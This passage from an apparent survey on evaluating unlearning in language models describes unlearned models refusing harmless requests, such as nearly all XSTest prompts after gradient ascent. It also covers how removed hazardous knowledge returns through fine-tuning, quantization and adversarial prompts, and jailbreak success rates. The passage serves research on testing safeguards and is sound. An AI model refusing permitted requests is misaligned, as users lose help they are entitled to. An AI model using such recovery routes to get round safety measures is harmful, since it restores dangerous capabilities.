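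The objection is convincing for quantization but less so for relearning. Unlearning may make a model harder to train, in which case a small gain accurately reflects that difficulty.

Before measuring robustness in either test, the researchers removed models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and models that still knew the facts according to the metric being tested. Each metric was therefore tested on a somewhat different set of models, so small differences between the robustness scores mean little.

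Lee, Kim and Jo also propose a metric based on the model's internal representations. They copy these from the unlearned model into the original model, layer by layer, and measure how much less probable the correct answer becomes. They divide this drop by the drop that the retain model's representations cause. A ratio of 1 means that the layer carries no more of the fact than a layer in a model that never learned it, while 0 means that the fact is intact. The metric scored 0.95 overall, the highest in their test, but they were evaluating their own metric, and it requires both the original model and a retain model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has since extended the test of faithfulness and robustness to models that process images as well as text.

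### From invented authors to hazardous knowledge

OpenUnlearning tested twelve metrics, but multiple-choice accuracy, refusal rate and judged harmfulness were not among them. Most claims about hazardous knowledge depend on these three measures, which have had no comparable test on models with a known training history. StrongREJECT's agreement with human raters is a different kind of evidence, because the raters judged answers and could not know what knowledge the models contained.

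A comparable test would need models that certainly never learned the hazardous material. For virology, that would mean training them from scratch on filtered text. *Deep Ignorance* is about this kind of filtering, and models trained this way might eventually serve for the test, though no filter can guarantee that every relevant passage is gone.

Hazardous knowledge is also more scattered than facts about invented authors. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on another unlearning method, notes that it overlaps substantially with the general training data. *SHRED* (2026) searched the texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning for keywords from the correct answer to each question. It found at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A method could therefore remove everything it was given and still leave the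 answers to many questions in place. The same metric might then give a low score on TOFU and a high one on WMDP because the data differ, however good the method is.

Test questions that closely resemble the forget set can make forgetting look more complete than it is. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) generated substitute texts related to the forget set and scored unlearned models on both. It reports cases in which seven existing metrics showed weaker forgetting on the substitutes than on the original texts. It also reports such inconsistencies across three models, three data sets and two methods, NPO and RMU. OpenUnlearning reduces this problem by paraphrasing its questions, but the paraphrased questions still test the same facts. Someone who wants to make a weapon can ask about a related fact and reason from there.

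The hardest difference to reconcile is what counts as knowing. An invented author's birthplace is a single fact with a short correct answer, so extraction strength can be measured against something definite. Hazardous knowledge includes procedures, judgement about what can go wrong, and the ability to adapt a method when a material is missing. A model could fail to recite any particular passage and still explain the procedure in its own words. WMDP doesn't measure hazardous knowledge directly either. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote questions about its precursors, neighbours and components, because a public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would have helped attackers.

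## Measuring what the model keeps

The utility a model keeps after unlearning consists of general knowledge, the ability to write and follow instructions, knowledge closely related to the target, and willingness to answer harmless requests. A method can preserve one of these and ruin another.

Suppose a method has removed a model's knowledge of the last step in making tarvolin. A user asks which river flows through Vienna, requests a three-sentence summary of a letter, asks why many reactions slow down in the cold, and asks which treaty bans poison gas. Each request belongs to a different row of the table. The question about cold reactions tests ordinary chemistry closely related to the removed knowledge, and the treaty question is harmless but contains the alarming phrase "poison gas".

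| Kind of utility | Common tests |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU and other multiple-choice exams |
| Writing and following instructions | GSM8K (school mathematics problems), IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit), MT-Bench (conversation) |
| Knowledge close to the target | Retain-set questions in TOFU and MUSE, neighbouring facts in RWKU, single MMLU subjects such as virology |
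| Willingness to answer harmless requests | XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench |

Work on hazardous knowledge relies mostly on the first row. In the overview by Fan and colleagues, seven of the twelve methods have a multiple-choice utility result alongside WMDP, but only three have one based on written answers. Researchers test the last two rows even less often.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Fan and colleagues ran all twelve methods on Llama-3 8B Instruct, using the biology part of WMDP. Five of the methods are in the NPO family, four are in the RMU family, and three train the model to give rejections. The researchers measured both forgetting and utility with multiple-choice and free-answer tests. For utility, the multiple-choice tests were MMLU, TruthfulQA and MathQA, and the free-answer tests were IFEval and GSM8K.

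The written test measures forgetting with an entailment score, which is the share of questions where a separate language model judges that the answer implies the correct one. Each prompt includes two examples in the form "C. tiger", so that the tested model will write one of the four options instead of answering freely. The score therefore measures whether a model can still produce the right option, and is little evidence of whether it could explain the subject.

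One WMDP question shows the difference between the two formats. The original model wrote out the correct option. After unlearning with NPO, the model repeated the string "@nate", and after RMU it wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone". In the other format, which compares the scores a model gives to the four answer letters, both unlearned models chose the same wrong letter.

The scores behind these choices were very different. NPO pushed the scores of all four letters close to zero and gave its highest scores to meaningless tokens. RMU roughly kept the original spread of scores but changed their order. A multiple-choice test compares only the four letters, so it cannot detect that the NPO model would never write any of them.

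NPO and RMU did about equally well on the multiple-choice tests, but NPO did much worse on IFEval and GSM8K, which Fan and colleagues attribute to over-forgetting. They published the free-answer results only as plots, but their appendix gives exact values for two of the multiple-choice tests. The methods were similar in forgetting, with WMDP accuracy at 28% after NPO and 27% after RMU, but MMLU accuracy was 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU. That MMLU gap is already a reason to doubt NPO. The methods' utility looks similar only when MMLU is averaged with the other two exams, because a 14-point gap on one of three equally weighted tests changes the average by less than five points.

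*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) gives independent evidence of a gap between multiple-choice and generated answers. In one experiment, NPO lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 62.2% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and from 39.6% to 1.0% on GSM8K. Guessing explains little of the difference, because CommonsenseQA has five options and the unlearned model kept about four fifths of the original's margin over the 20% expected by chance. Part of the gap may come from the kind of task, however, since one mistake in a chain of calculations can make the final answer wrong. If so, GSM8K scores would overstate the damage to simpler writing.

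Fan and colleagues also averaged the two formats, separately for forgetting and for utility. Using both averages, they rank methods that scramble representations first, those that train rejections second, and those that push outputs away last. The best methods in these families were RMU, DPO and SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO), respectively. They ranked the families by comparing the two averages on a plot, and a reader who cared more about forgetting could reasonably reverse the order, because the last-place family generally produced the most forgetting. Its lead in forgetting is partly an artefact, since a model that writes "@nate" gets a perfect entailment score.

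The rejection methods look weakest on multiple-choice forgetting, because learning to write a rejection need not change which answer letter is most probable. DPO also shows no clear advantage on MMLU over NPO and its relatives, and earlier researchers had concluded that it offered none. However, the DPO model stayed close to the original on IFEval and GSM8K, so the standard pair of tests, WMDP and MMLU, does not measure this method's main strength. TAR, a relative of RMU, is more tamper-resistant but did markedly worse on the free-answer tests.

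### Knowledge next to the target

None of these five utility tests isolates ordinary biology, the knowledge most at risk from biosecurity unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) scored MMLU's virology and college biology questions separately, as neighbours of the WMDP biology questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 69.8% to 32.9%, and accuracy on the neighbouring subjects fell from 77.5% to 60.0%. Overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 66.3% to 64.3% because those subjects make up a small part of the exam.

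The neighbour scores move in steps of 2.5 points, as they would on a test of 40 questions. On a test of that size, RMU's loss would be seven questions, and a gap of one or two questions between methods means little. On Zephyr-7B, the neighbour score was five points higher after NPO than before, which is more likely noise than a gain in biology knowledge.

Ataee and Triantafillou also looked for damage that the questions might miss. They measured how sensitive the model's predictions on a text were to small changes in each parameter, and how much unlearning changed that pattern of sensitivity. DPO changed it by 17.8% on neighbouring texts and 7.6% on the target texts, although accuracy on the neighbouring questions fell by only 6.6% of its original value. They then compared damage to the target with damage to its neighbours, using both this internal measure and the test scores. Across the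 twelve methods, the two comparisons were almost uncorrelated. The experiment doesn't show whether the internal changes are harmless or multiple-choice questions are too coarse to detect them.

Grading written answers reveals larger losses than multiple-choice tests do. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) had a language model write harmless questions about keywords from the forget set. They removed questions answerable from the forget set, then had a judge model grade the replies from 1 to 10. After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%, but its average grade on 105 such questions fell from 7.8 to 4.5. Almost half of the unlearned model's replies received the lowest grade. For example, it could no longer coherently explain how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine.

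The ranking of methods can depend on which kind of utility is measured, as it did for three other methods that Ko and colleagues tested on general harmful content. A version of gradient ascent left the average neighbour grade at 2.3, while LLMU, which also trains on mismatched answers, left it at 3.5. On MT-Bench, which tests conversation, the order was reversed, and gradient ascent scored 5.5 to LLMU's 5.1. NPO did better than both on neighbour grade and MT-Bench. Its MMLU score didn't fall, but its neighbour grade dropped from 7.3 to 3.7.

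Ko and colleagues report that 98.7% of a set of 75 questions received the lowest grade after RMU. They had trained a second model to search for questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and kept those with the worst results. The figure therefore shows that such failures exist and that a search can find them, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

Ko and colleagues then trained the LLMU model on the questions it had failed. Its neighbour grade recovered to more than 7, but its share of harmful answers rose from zero to 10% or 90%, depending on the training objective. A new search also found new failures. A good score on a fixed list of neighbouring questions therefore does little to guarantee that a model has kept its other knowledge, because a developer can train the model on those exact questions. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal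 Large Language Models* (2026) extends this work to models that process images, and counts both degraded answers and refusals of harmless questions as losses.

An average score can also hide uneven forgetting within the target knowledge. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) divides cybersecurity knowledge into separate concepts and estimates a model's command of each. Gradient ascent and NPO weakened knowledge of the target concepts, but also of some concepts the model should have kept. In some cases, the model retained most of its knowledge of reconnaissance, a target concept, even though overall accuracy suggested that unlearning had succeeded.

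### Harmless requests that the model refuses

*Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, the most common test, has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including prompts that use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and prompts about violence in a game. OKTest has 300 safe questions that contain sensitive words. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and people checked them.

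Over-refusal rates from different papers are hard to compare because researchers count refusals differently. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses XSTest and part of OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts in ten sensitive categories, and counts both direct and indirect refusals. Others count only complete refusals. The usual tests also cover a narrow range of requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) points out that they count a refusal as mistaken only if the prompt is plainly safe. They leave out requests for help getting round an unjust or absurd rule, where refusing may also be a mistake.

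A test of over-refusal cannot replace the other utility tests, because a model that answers the question about coke with nonsense hasn't refused and can still get a perfect score.

MUBench, which predates the study by Fan and colleagues, measures over-refusal alongside safety and utility. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The gains do not make up for the losses*, built it from 18 data sets: four of harmful requests, two for over-refusal (XSTest and OKTest) and twelve for utility. They added ten kinds of jailbreak and tested seven unlearning methods on three models with about seven billion parameters each. The forget set contained 1,400 examples of harmful content, so the methods targeted harmful behaviour in general rather than one field of knowledge.

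Earlier evaluations counted blank or irrelevant replies to harmful requests as successes. Zhao and colleagues counted only meaningful refusals, and stopped each method before the model began to write nonsense. Three people judged the replies to the harmless prompts, and only full refusals counted as over-refusal. The table gives some of the results for Llama-2-Chat-7B. HarmfulQA is one of the four sets of harmful requests, and the jailbreak column averages all ten kinds of jailbreak. The exam average covers every utility test except MT-Bench, which is scored from 1 to 10.

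| Method | HarmfulQA refused | Jailbreaks that worked | XSTest refused | Exam average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.2% | 53.3% | 8.0% | 51.3 | 4.96 |
| Gradient ascent | 95.9% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 47.9 | 2.65 |
| NPO | 92.8% | 39.3% | 54.8% | 50.2 | 4.07 |
| Task vector | 92.2% | 25.6% | 46.0% | 51.4 | 4.17 |
| RMU | 67.7% | 52.6% | 8.0% | 51.2 | 5.06 |

Gradient ascent stopped nearly all jailbreaks, but the model then refused almost every harmless prompt in XSTest. Its exam average fell by only 3.4 points, while its MT-Bench score nearly halved. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to most of the exams being multiple choice. They also found that the model did worse in conversation mainly because it refused too often, criticising the user's wording or declining to help. An MT-Bench score therefore depends on both willingness to answer and writing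 ability, and a low score doesn't show which of the two a method has damaged.

The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data and subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters. It preserved the model's average exam score but made the model refuse almost half of the XSTest prompts.

A good utility score is informative only alongside evidence that the method removed what it was meant to remove. RMU preserved the model's utility by changing almost nothing, and its sample answer to a harmful request was nearly identical to the original model's. RMU was the strongest method overall in the comparison by Fan and colleagues, where the target was biology rather than harmful behaviour.

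Zhao and colleagues describe a trilemma between safety, over-refusal and utility. Their results for Llama-2-Chat support this strongly, but the increase in over-refusal and loss of utility varied greatly between models. On Mistral-7B, NPO raised refusals on HarmfulQA from 14.5% to 89.4%, while refusals on XSTest rose from 0% to 11.6% and MT-Bench fell only from 5.64 to 5.49. Jailbreaks still worked in 75.7% of cases, however, so the safety gain was shallower than the HarmfulQA result suggests. Gradient ascent, which had a drastic effect on Llama-2-Chat, barely affected Mistral. Zhao and colleagues suggest that unlearning works by pushing requests towards a refusal response the model already has, and that this response is more distinct in Llama-2-Chat because its developers trained it on human preferences.

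A test that supplied training data no longer measures what the model has kept. In MUBench, most of the methods used TruthfulQA as their retain set, and one of them, Ethos, raised the TruthfulQA score from 37.8 to 61.4 while the exam average fell by almost seven points.

### Utility as a score or as a minimum

Once researchers have chosen a utility test, they still have to decide how it enters the comparison. They can add utility to the score, so that a gain in one quantity makes up for a loss in the other. A simple version is

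$$S = wU - H$$

where $U$ is utility, $H$ is the accuracy that remains on hazardous questions, and the weight $w$ says how many points of forgetting one point of utility is worth. Alternatively, they can set a minimum and choose the method with the lowest $H$ among those that satisfy

$$U \geq (1-\tau)\,U_0$$

where $U_0$ is the original model's utility and $\tau$ is the largest loss allowed. TamperBench, for instance, uses a limit of 10%.

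Ataee and Triantafillou's results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much this decision matters. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and "ordinary biology" means the neighbouring MMLU subjects.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Ordinary biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8% | 66.3% | 77.5% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 64.3% | 60.0% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 60.4% | 47.5% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 63.1% | 72.5% |
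| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 26.9% | 25.0% |

Applying each rule to all twelve methods in the study gives three different winners:

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Highest score, with MMLU as utility and $w = 1$ | Adaptive-RMU |
| Lose at most 10% of MMLU | Adaptive-RMU |
| Lose at most 5% of MMLU | RMU |
| Highest score, with ordinary biology as utility and $w = 1$ | RMU |
| Lose at most 10% of ordinary biology | NPO |

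The last two rows use the same measurements and the same kind of utility. RMU has the best score because it forgets far more than NPO, which outweighs its loss of ordinary biology. The minimum excludes RMU because it lost 23% of its original accuracy on ordinary biology. The ranking also depends on the weight $w$. With MMLU as utility, RMU overtakes Adaptive-RMU once $w$ exceeds about 1.5.

A score can rank a useless model above an intact one. With MMLU and $w = 1$, gradient ascent scores 2.2 points because it leaves the model guessing on both tests, while the original model scores −3.5. A minimum prevents this, so it is the better choice for a developer who has to release a working product.

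A minimum gives no credit for utility above the limit, and it can disqualify a method over a trivial difference. If the ordinary biology test has 40 questions, a 10% limit allows a model to lose three correct answers. NPO lost two and SimNPO lost four, so NPO passes and SimNPO fails. The limit was also applied to only one version of each method. A milder version of RMU might have passed and still removed more of the target knowledge than NPO.

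Researchers can also require a minimum level of forgetting. Ko and colleagues trained each model with one of their three methods for general harmful content until a classifier found no harmful answers to the forget set, and only then compared utility. This suits cases where any remaining harm is unacceptable, but it makes methods look more destructive than they would under a looser requirement.

If a developer required WMDP biology accuracy below 35% and a loss of no more than 10% on ordinary biology, none of the twelve methods would qualify on Llama-3.1-8B.

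## Whether forgotten knowledge comes back

Most of the scores so far describe a model immediately after unlearning. Users may then fine-tune the model, compress it, or look for prompts that make it reveal the target knowledge. *Robustness of forgetting* is the extent to which the model still lacks that knowledge under these conditions. Researchers measure it by giving the same knowledge test before and after each intervention, so a flaw in the test also distorts the robustness result.

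### Four tests of robustness

Suppose a developer has used unlearning to remove the temperature for tarvolin from an open-weight model.

In a relearning test, evaluators train the unlearned model on data about the topic it was meant to forget, such as papers on poison gases. If the model then correctly states a fact that unlearning was meant to remove, anyone with similar papers and some computing power could undo the unlearning. The result doesn't show whether the model had kept the fact or learned it from the papers.

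Fine-tuning on an unrelated task uses data such as school mathematics problems. If the model can then give the temperature again, it must have kept it in some form, because the problems don't contain it. A company that fine-tunes the model on its own paperwork could also accidentally restore dangerous knowledge without noticing.

Quantization only rounds a model's parameters, so a fact that returns afterwards was never removed. By quantizing the model, ordinary users can recover the fact as easily as attackers can.

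Some attacks use hostile prompts, written by hand or found by a program, and leave the model's parameters unchanged. If such a prompt works, anyone who can chat with the model can get the knowledge, even when the developer keeps the parameters private. A successful prompt is good evidence that the model retained the knowledge only if the prompt doesn't supply the answer. An ordinary prompt in another language may also work, because unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025).

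A badly damaged model can pass all four tests, so robustness scores also need a utility score next to them.

### Old knowledge or new learning

The training data in a relearning test can contain the answer being tested. If a tester trains the unlearned model on ten papers about tarvolin and one of them gives the temperature, a correct answer afterwards doesn't show that the model knew it before.

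One control, which Dorna and colleagues used when they tested metrics, is to give a retain model the same training as the unlearned model and count only the unlearned model's extra gain as returning knowledge. This assumes that both models learn equally easily. It also requires a retain model, which Shankar and colleagues consider infeasible to train for modern language models.

The other control is to withhold some of the facts from the retraining. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning to a set of independent facts and split them into two parts, $T$ and $V$. They then retrained the model on $T$ and tested it on $V$. If unlearning had merely suppressed a whole subject, retraining on $T$ might lift the suppression and expose $V$. Retraining on $T$ could not teach the model $V$, because knowing the year of one historical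 event doesn't reveal the year of another.

They also give an exact definition of complete removal:

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

Here $Y$ is the answer to a question, treated as a random variable, $\theta$ is the parameters after the original training, and $U$ is the unlearning method. $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The paper's example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The definition is met if inspecting the unlearned parameters would not help anyone tell which year was in the training data. Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real model, so accuracy on $V$ after retraining serves as an estimate. High accuracy implies that the information was still there, but low accuracy is weaker evidence of removal, because a better attack might have found more.

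Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. They trained on four fifths of the facts and tested on the rest. Unlearning used plain text and the test used multiple-choice questions, so that a method couldn't succeed by blocking one format. They summarised the outcome as

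$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

For versions that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates the result because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, a model that had forgotten the material would still score about 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is still about 80% of the original knowledge after correcting for guessing.

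They also tested random birthdays, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. After comparing the results with those from the other data sets, they warn that tests on facts learned through fine-tuning may overestimate how robust unlearning is. TOFU and MUSE both rely on such facts.

Withholding facts works only if the facts are independent, and *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, shows that they may not be. The researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these authors, yet after training it did significantly better on questions it had not seen. TOFU must therefore contain patterns that help a model guess. An author's name might suggest a birthplace,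 and practice with the question format might also help. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could mistake it for returning knowledge.

This objection is weaker when the retraining is very short. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU had lowered a model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on just five examples from the retain set raised it back to 62.4%. Those five examples weren't about the target knowledge, so they could hardly have taught the model that much biology.

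Hostile prompts raise the same question, because a long enough prompt could contain the answers. Łucki and colleagues had also used a program to find a string of text that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to almost 55% on about 1,300 questions. Naming one of four options takes two bits of information, so Feng and colleagues estimate that the correct answers amounted to

$$1300\times 2\times 0.55 = 1430 \text{ bits}$$

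The string could hold about 1,500, which shows only that it had room for the answers. The program had used fewer than ten questions in its search, and it is hard to see how it could have encoded the answers to all the others. In a further experiment, a string found with the help of a model that had memorised the test raised a different model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried some answers from one model to the other, but it may also have helped the second model use what it already knew.

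The more damaging finding is that the score depends on the format of the answer. With a hostile prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but only 26.3% when they checked what it wrote. Someone looking for help with a weapon needs the written answer, so the letter score probably exaggerates the danger. But the written score could be too low if the prompt disrupts the model's writing.

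Feng and colleagues also tested memorisation through compression. The adversarial compression ratio of a text is

$$\text{ACR}=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the text and $|x^*|$ is the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce it. If four words are enough to make a model recite the eight-word sentence about tarvolin, the ratio is 2, and the model must have supplied some of the sentence itself. They adapted the idea to WMDP by looking for short additions to a question that would produce the correct answer. When the model only had to choose among four letters, RMU and NPO both reduced the success rate slightly. When the correct letter had to be the most probable of all possible tokens, both reduced it a lot. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU still reduced the success rate, but NPO raised it above that of the original model. An evaluator who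 used only one of these formats could conclude that the two methods were equally good or that one had made matters worse.

They recommend that evaluators state how much information a test may add and report results for every answer format. If a model can still reproduce a text from a much shorter prompt, they consider that enough to show that unlearning has failed. If it can't, unlearning may still have failed, because a model can know a fact without having memorised any particular text.

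### How the ranking changes with the test

Fan and colleagues ran all four tests on their twelve methods, using the biology part of WMDP. For relearning, they trained on the forget set. For unrelated fine-tuning, they used mathematics problems, sentiment classification and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Relearning brought back more of the knowledge than unrelated fine-tuning did.

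Among methods with no special protection against tampering, those that push the model's outputs away from the original, such as NPO, generally resisted relearning better than those that scramble representations, such as RMU, or train the model to respond with rejections. Unrelated fine-tuning could reverse this order. Fan and colleagues give the example of RMU holding up better than NPO on the multiple-choice questions, but the reversal may not apply to every method in the two families. DPO was the rejection method most robust to unrelated fine-tuning, but it didn't keep this advantage under relearning.

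The best method therefore depends on how the model is likely to be trained afterwards. Resistance to relearning matters most when attackers are likely to train it on hazardous text, while resistance to unrelated fine-tuning matters most when many well-meaning users will adapt it.

Methods that push outputs away were also better at resisting hostile prompts. Fan and colleagues suggest that the resulting models may reveal less because they have become worse at writing. The same damage might explain why they resist relearning, though the experiment doesn't test this. If so, part of their robustness comes from over-forgetting and isn't a good reason to prefer these methods.

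Protective additions helped in most cases. Two extended versions of NPO resisted both relearning and unrelated fine-tuning better than plain NPO, and TAR resisted both better than RMU. One of the NPO versions had used the fine-tuning test's mathematics data set during unlearning, so its resistance in that test came partly from prior exposure to the data. RMU with latent adversarial training, which trains the model under perturbations of its internal representations, showed no consistent improvement over RMU.

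The finding about relearning may not hold in other set-ups. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used the same starting model, Llama-3 8B Instruct, and found the opposite for one pair of methods. They tested eight unlearning methods at eight stages of training each, plus one model that other researchers had released, which made 65 models in all. Each model faced five kinds of hostile prompt and six kinds of tampering. To choose the best stage for each method, they calculated an unlearning score:

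$$S=\frac{(W_0-W)-(U_0-U)}{W_0-0.25}$$

$W_0$ and $W$ are the accuracies on the WMDP biology questions before and after unlearning, and 0.25 is the chance level. $U_0$ and $U$ are the corresponding utility scores, in which MT-Bench counts for half and two multiple-choice exams count for a quarter each. A score of 1 means the model can only guess on the hazardous biology questions and has lost no utility. Representation rerouting, a variant of RMU, lowered $W$ by 0.44 and $U$ by 0.01, so its score is $0.43/0.45 = 0.96$.

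The table shows the chosen model for each method. The two middle columns give the highest WMDP accuracy that any hostile prompt or kind of tampering produced.

| Method | WMDP biology | After hostile prompts | After tampering | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain loss) | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 | 0.17 |
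| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| ELM (trains refusal-like answers) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 | 0.85 |

In the first three columns, ELM has the lowest accuracy before any attack, gradient difference has the lowest after hostile prompts, and TAR has the lowest after tampering. Representation rerouting has the best unlearning score, but that score doesn't measure robustness. For example, ELM's unlearning score is almost perfect even though tampering restored all of the lost accuracy.

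Only TAR largely withstood tampering, but its model often failed to write fluent text, so Che and colleagues consider its robustness unremarkable. Among the models that still wrote well, RMU did best after tampering, although its accuracy rose to 57%. Gradient difference's accuracy rose further, to 67%, even though it belongs to the family that resisted relearning better in Fan and colleagues' comparison. The results may disagree partly because the table reports the worst outcome of six kinds of tampering, while Fan and colleagues used one way of relearning. Their ranking of the families is therefore not settled.

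The fine-tuning in this experiment lasted at most 16 steps (parameter updates). Some of it used biology papers from the forget set, so new learning could explain part of the recovery, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. A single step raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and one step is very little training for learning that much biology from scratch.

Che and colleagues argue that tampering tests are useful even for models whose parameters stay private. Nobody can try every prompt, so testing with known prompts gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. For 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two types of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five kinds of hostile prompt. This held for 60 of the 65 with private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the research team could not see. A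 developer could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve. The evidence comes from one starting model, and others may behave differently.

### Why rounding can restore a fact

The failure under quantization has a simple arithmetical explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested versions of gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE. Methods with a retain loss left an average of 21% of the target knowledge in place at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantization replaces each parameter $w$ by

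$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and the maximum is taken over a block of parameters. If the largest parameter in the block is 0.8, then $\Delta$ is 0.1 at four bits. Suppose unlearning has moved one parameter from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so quantization erases the change. At eight bits, $\Delta$ is only 0.00625, and the values become 0.519 and 0.538, which are still different.

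Unlearning methods tend to make small changes because large ones damage utility. The compressed unlearned model can therefore end up very close to the compressed original. Zhang and colleagues propose making larger changes to fewer parts of the network, but report that the results depend heavily on the settings.

Fan and colleagues found the same effect on MUSE but not on WMDP. Each pair in the table gives the result at full precision, then at four bits. Lower target scores and higher utility scores are better.

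| Benchmark | Method | Target score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Harry Potter | NPO | 2.1 → 30.3 | 55.3 → 48.8 |
| MUSE, Harry Potter | RMU | 24.4 → 8.2 | 59.6 → 25.8 |
| WMDP biology | NPO | 28% → 28% | 46% → 46% |
| WMDP biology | RMU | 27% → 26% | 60% → 56% |

On MUSE, quantization undid much of NPO's forgetting. The RMU model appears to have forgotten more after quantization, but its utility fell by more than half, so it was worse at answering questions in general. Eight-bit quantization hardly changed the target scores on either benchmark.

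Fan and colleagues conclude that removing hazardous knowledge is generally more robust to quantization than removing particular texts. This may be because their unlearning on WMDP changed the parameters more. They tried learning rates, which set the size of each update, up to five times the peak rate that Zhang and colleagues give for MUSE. Whatever the cause, the result from Fan and colleagues suggests that knowledge taught by fine-tuning is easier to recover through quantization, whereas Deeb and Roger's warning suggests that it is harder to recover through retraining. Results on MUSE may therefore understate robustness to quantization and overstate robustness to retraining.

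### Removing the text before training

A developer can keep knowledge from coming back by making sure that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on all the text and others on a version without documents on hazardous biology. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words. The stricter version removed all of these, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. In the milder version, during the last phase of training, a small language model checked the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

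The filtered models substantially resisted hostile fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Methods applied after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and the researchers report a more than tenfold improvement.

They mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues call representation rerouting and which ranked first on their unlearning score. Before any tampering, the two approaches performed about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. After fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles that weren't specifically about biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' hazardous knowledge didn't increase. Methods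 that scramble representations may resist unrelated fine-tuning better than NPO does, but that doesn't make the resulting models safe to fine-tune.

Filtered models also help to distinguish old knowledge from new learning. They resemble the retain model that researchers usually can't afford to train, and thousands of training steps on hazardous biology didn't bring them up to the unfiltered model's level. So when an unlearned model recovers most of its accuracy within 16 steps, it most likely still had the knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in size and training, but it answers much of the objection that relearning tests merely teach the model the material again.

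O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but that finding doesn't cover ordinary biology. The models were also weak for their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions and didn't train any of the models to follow instructions. Larger models might infer more of the missing knowledge from what remains.

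Resistance for 10,000 steps is also weaker protection than it sounds, as the researchers acknowledge, because anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect suitable training text to be the greater obstacle, and point out that the WMDP data sets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. But an attacker wouldn't need the questions, so the text alone might cost much less.

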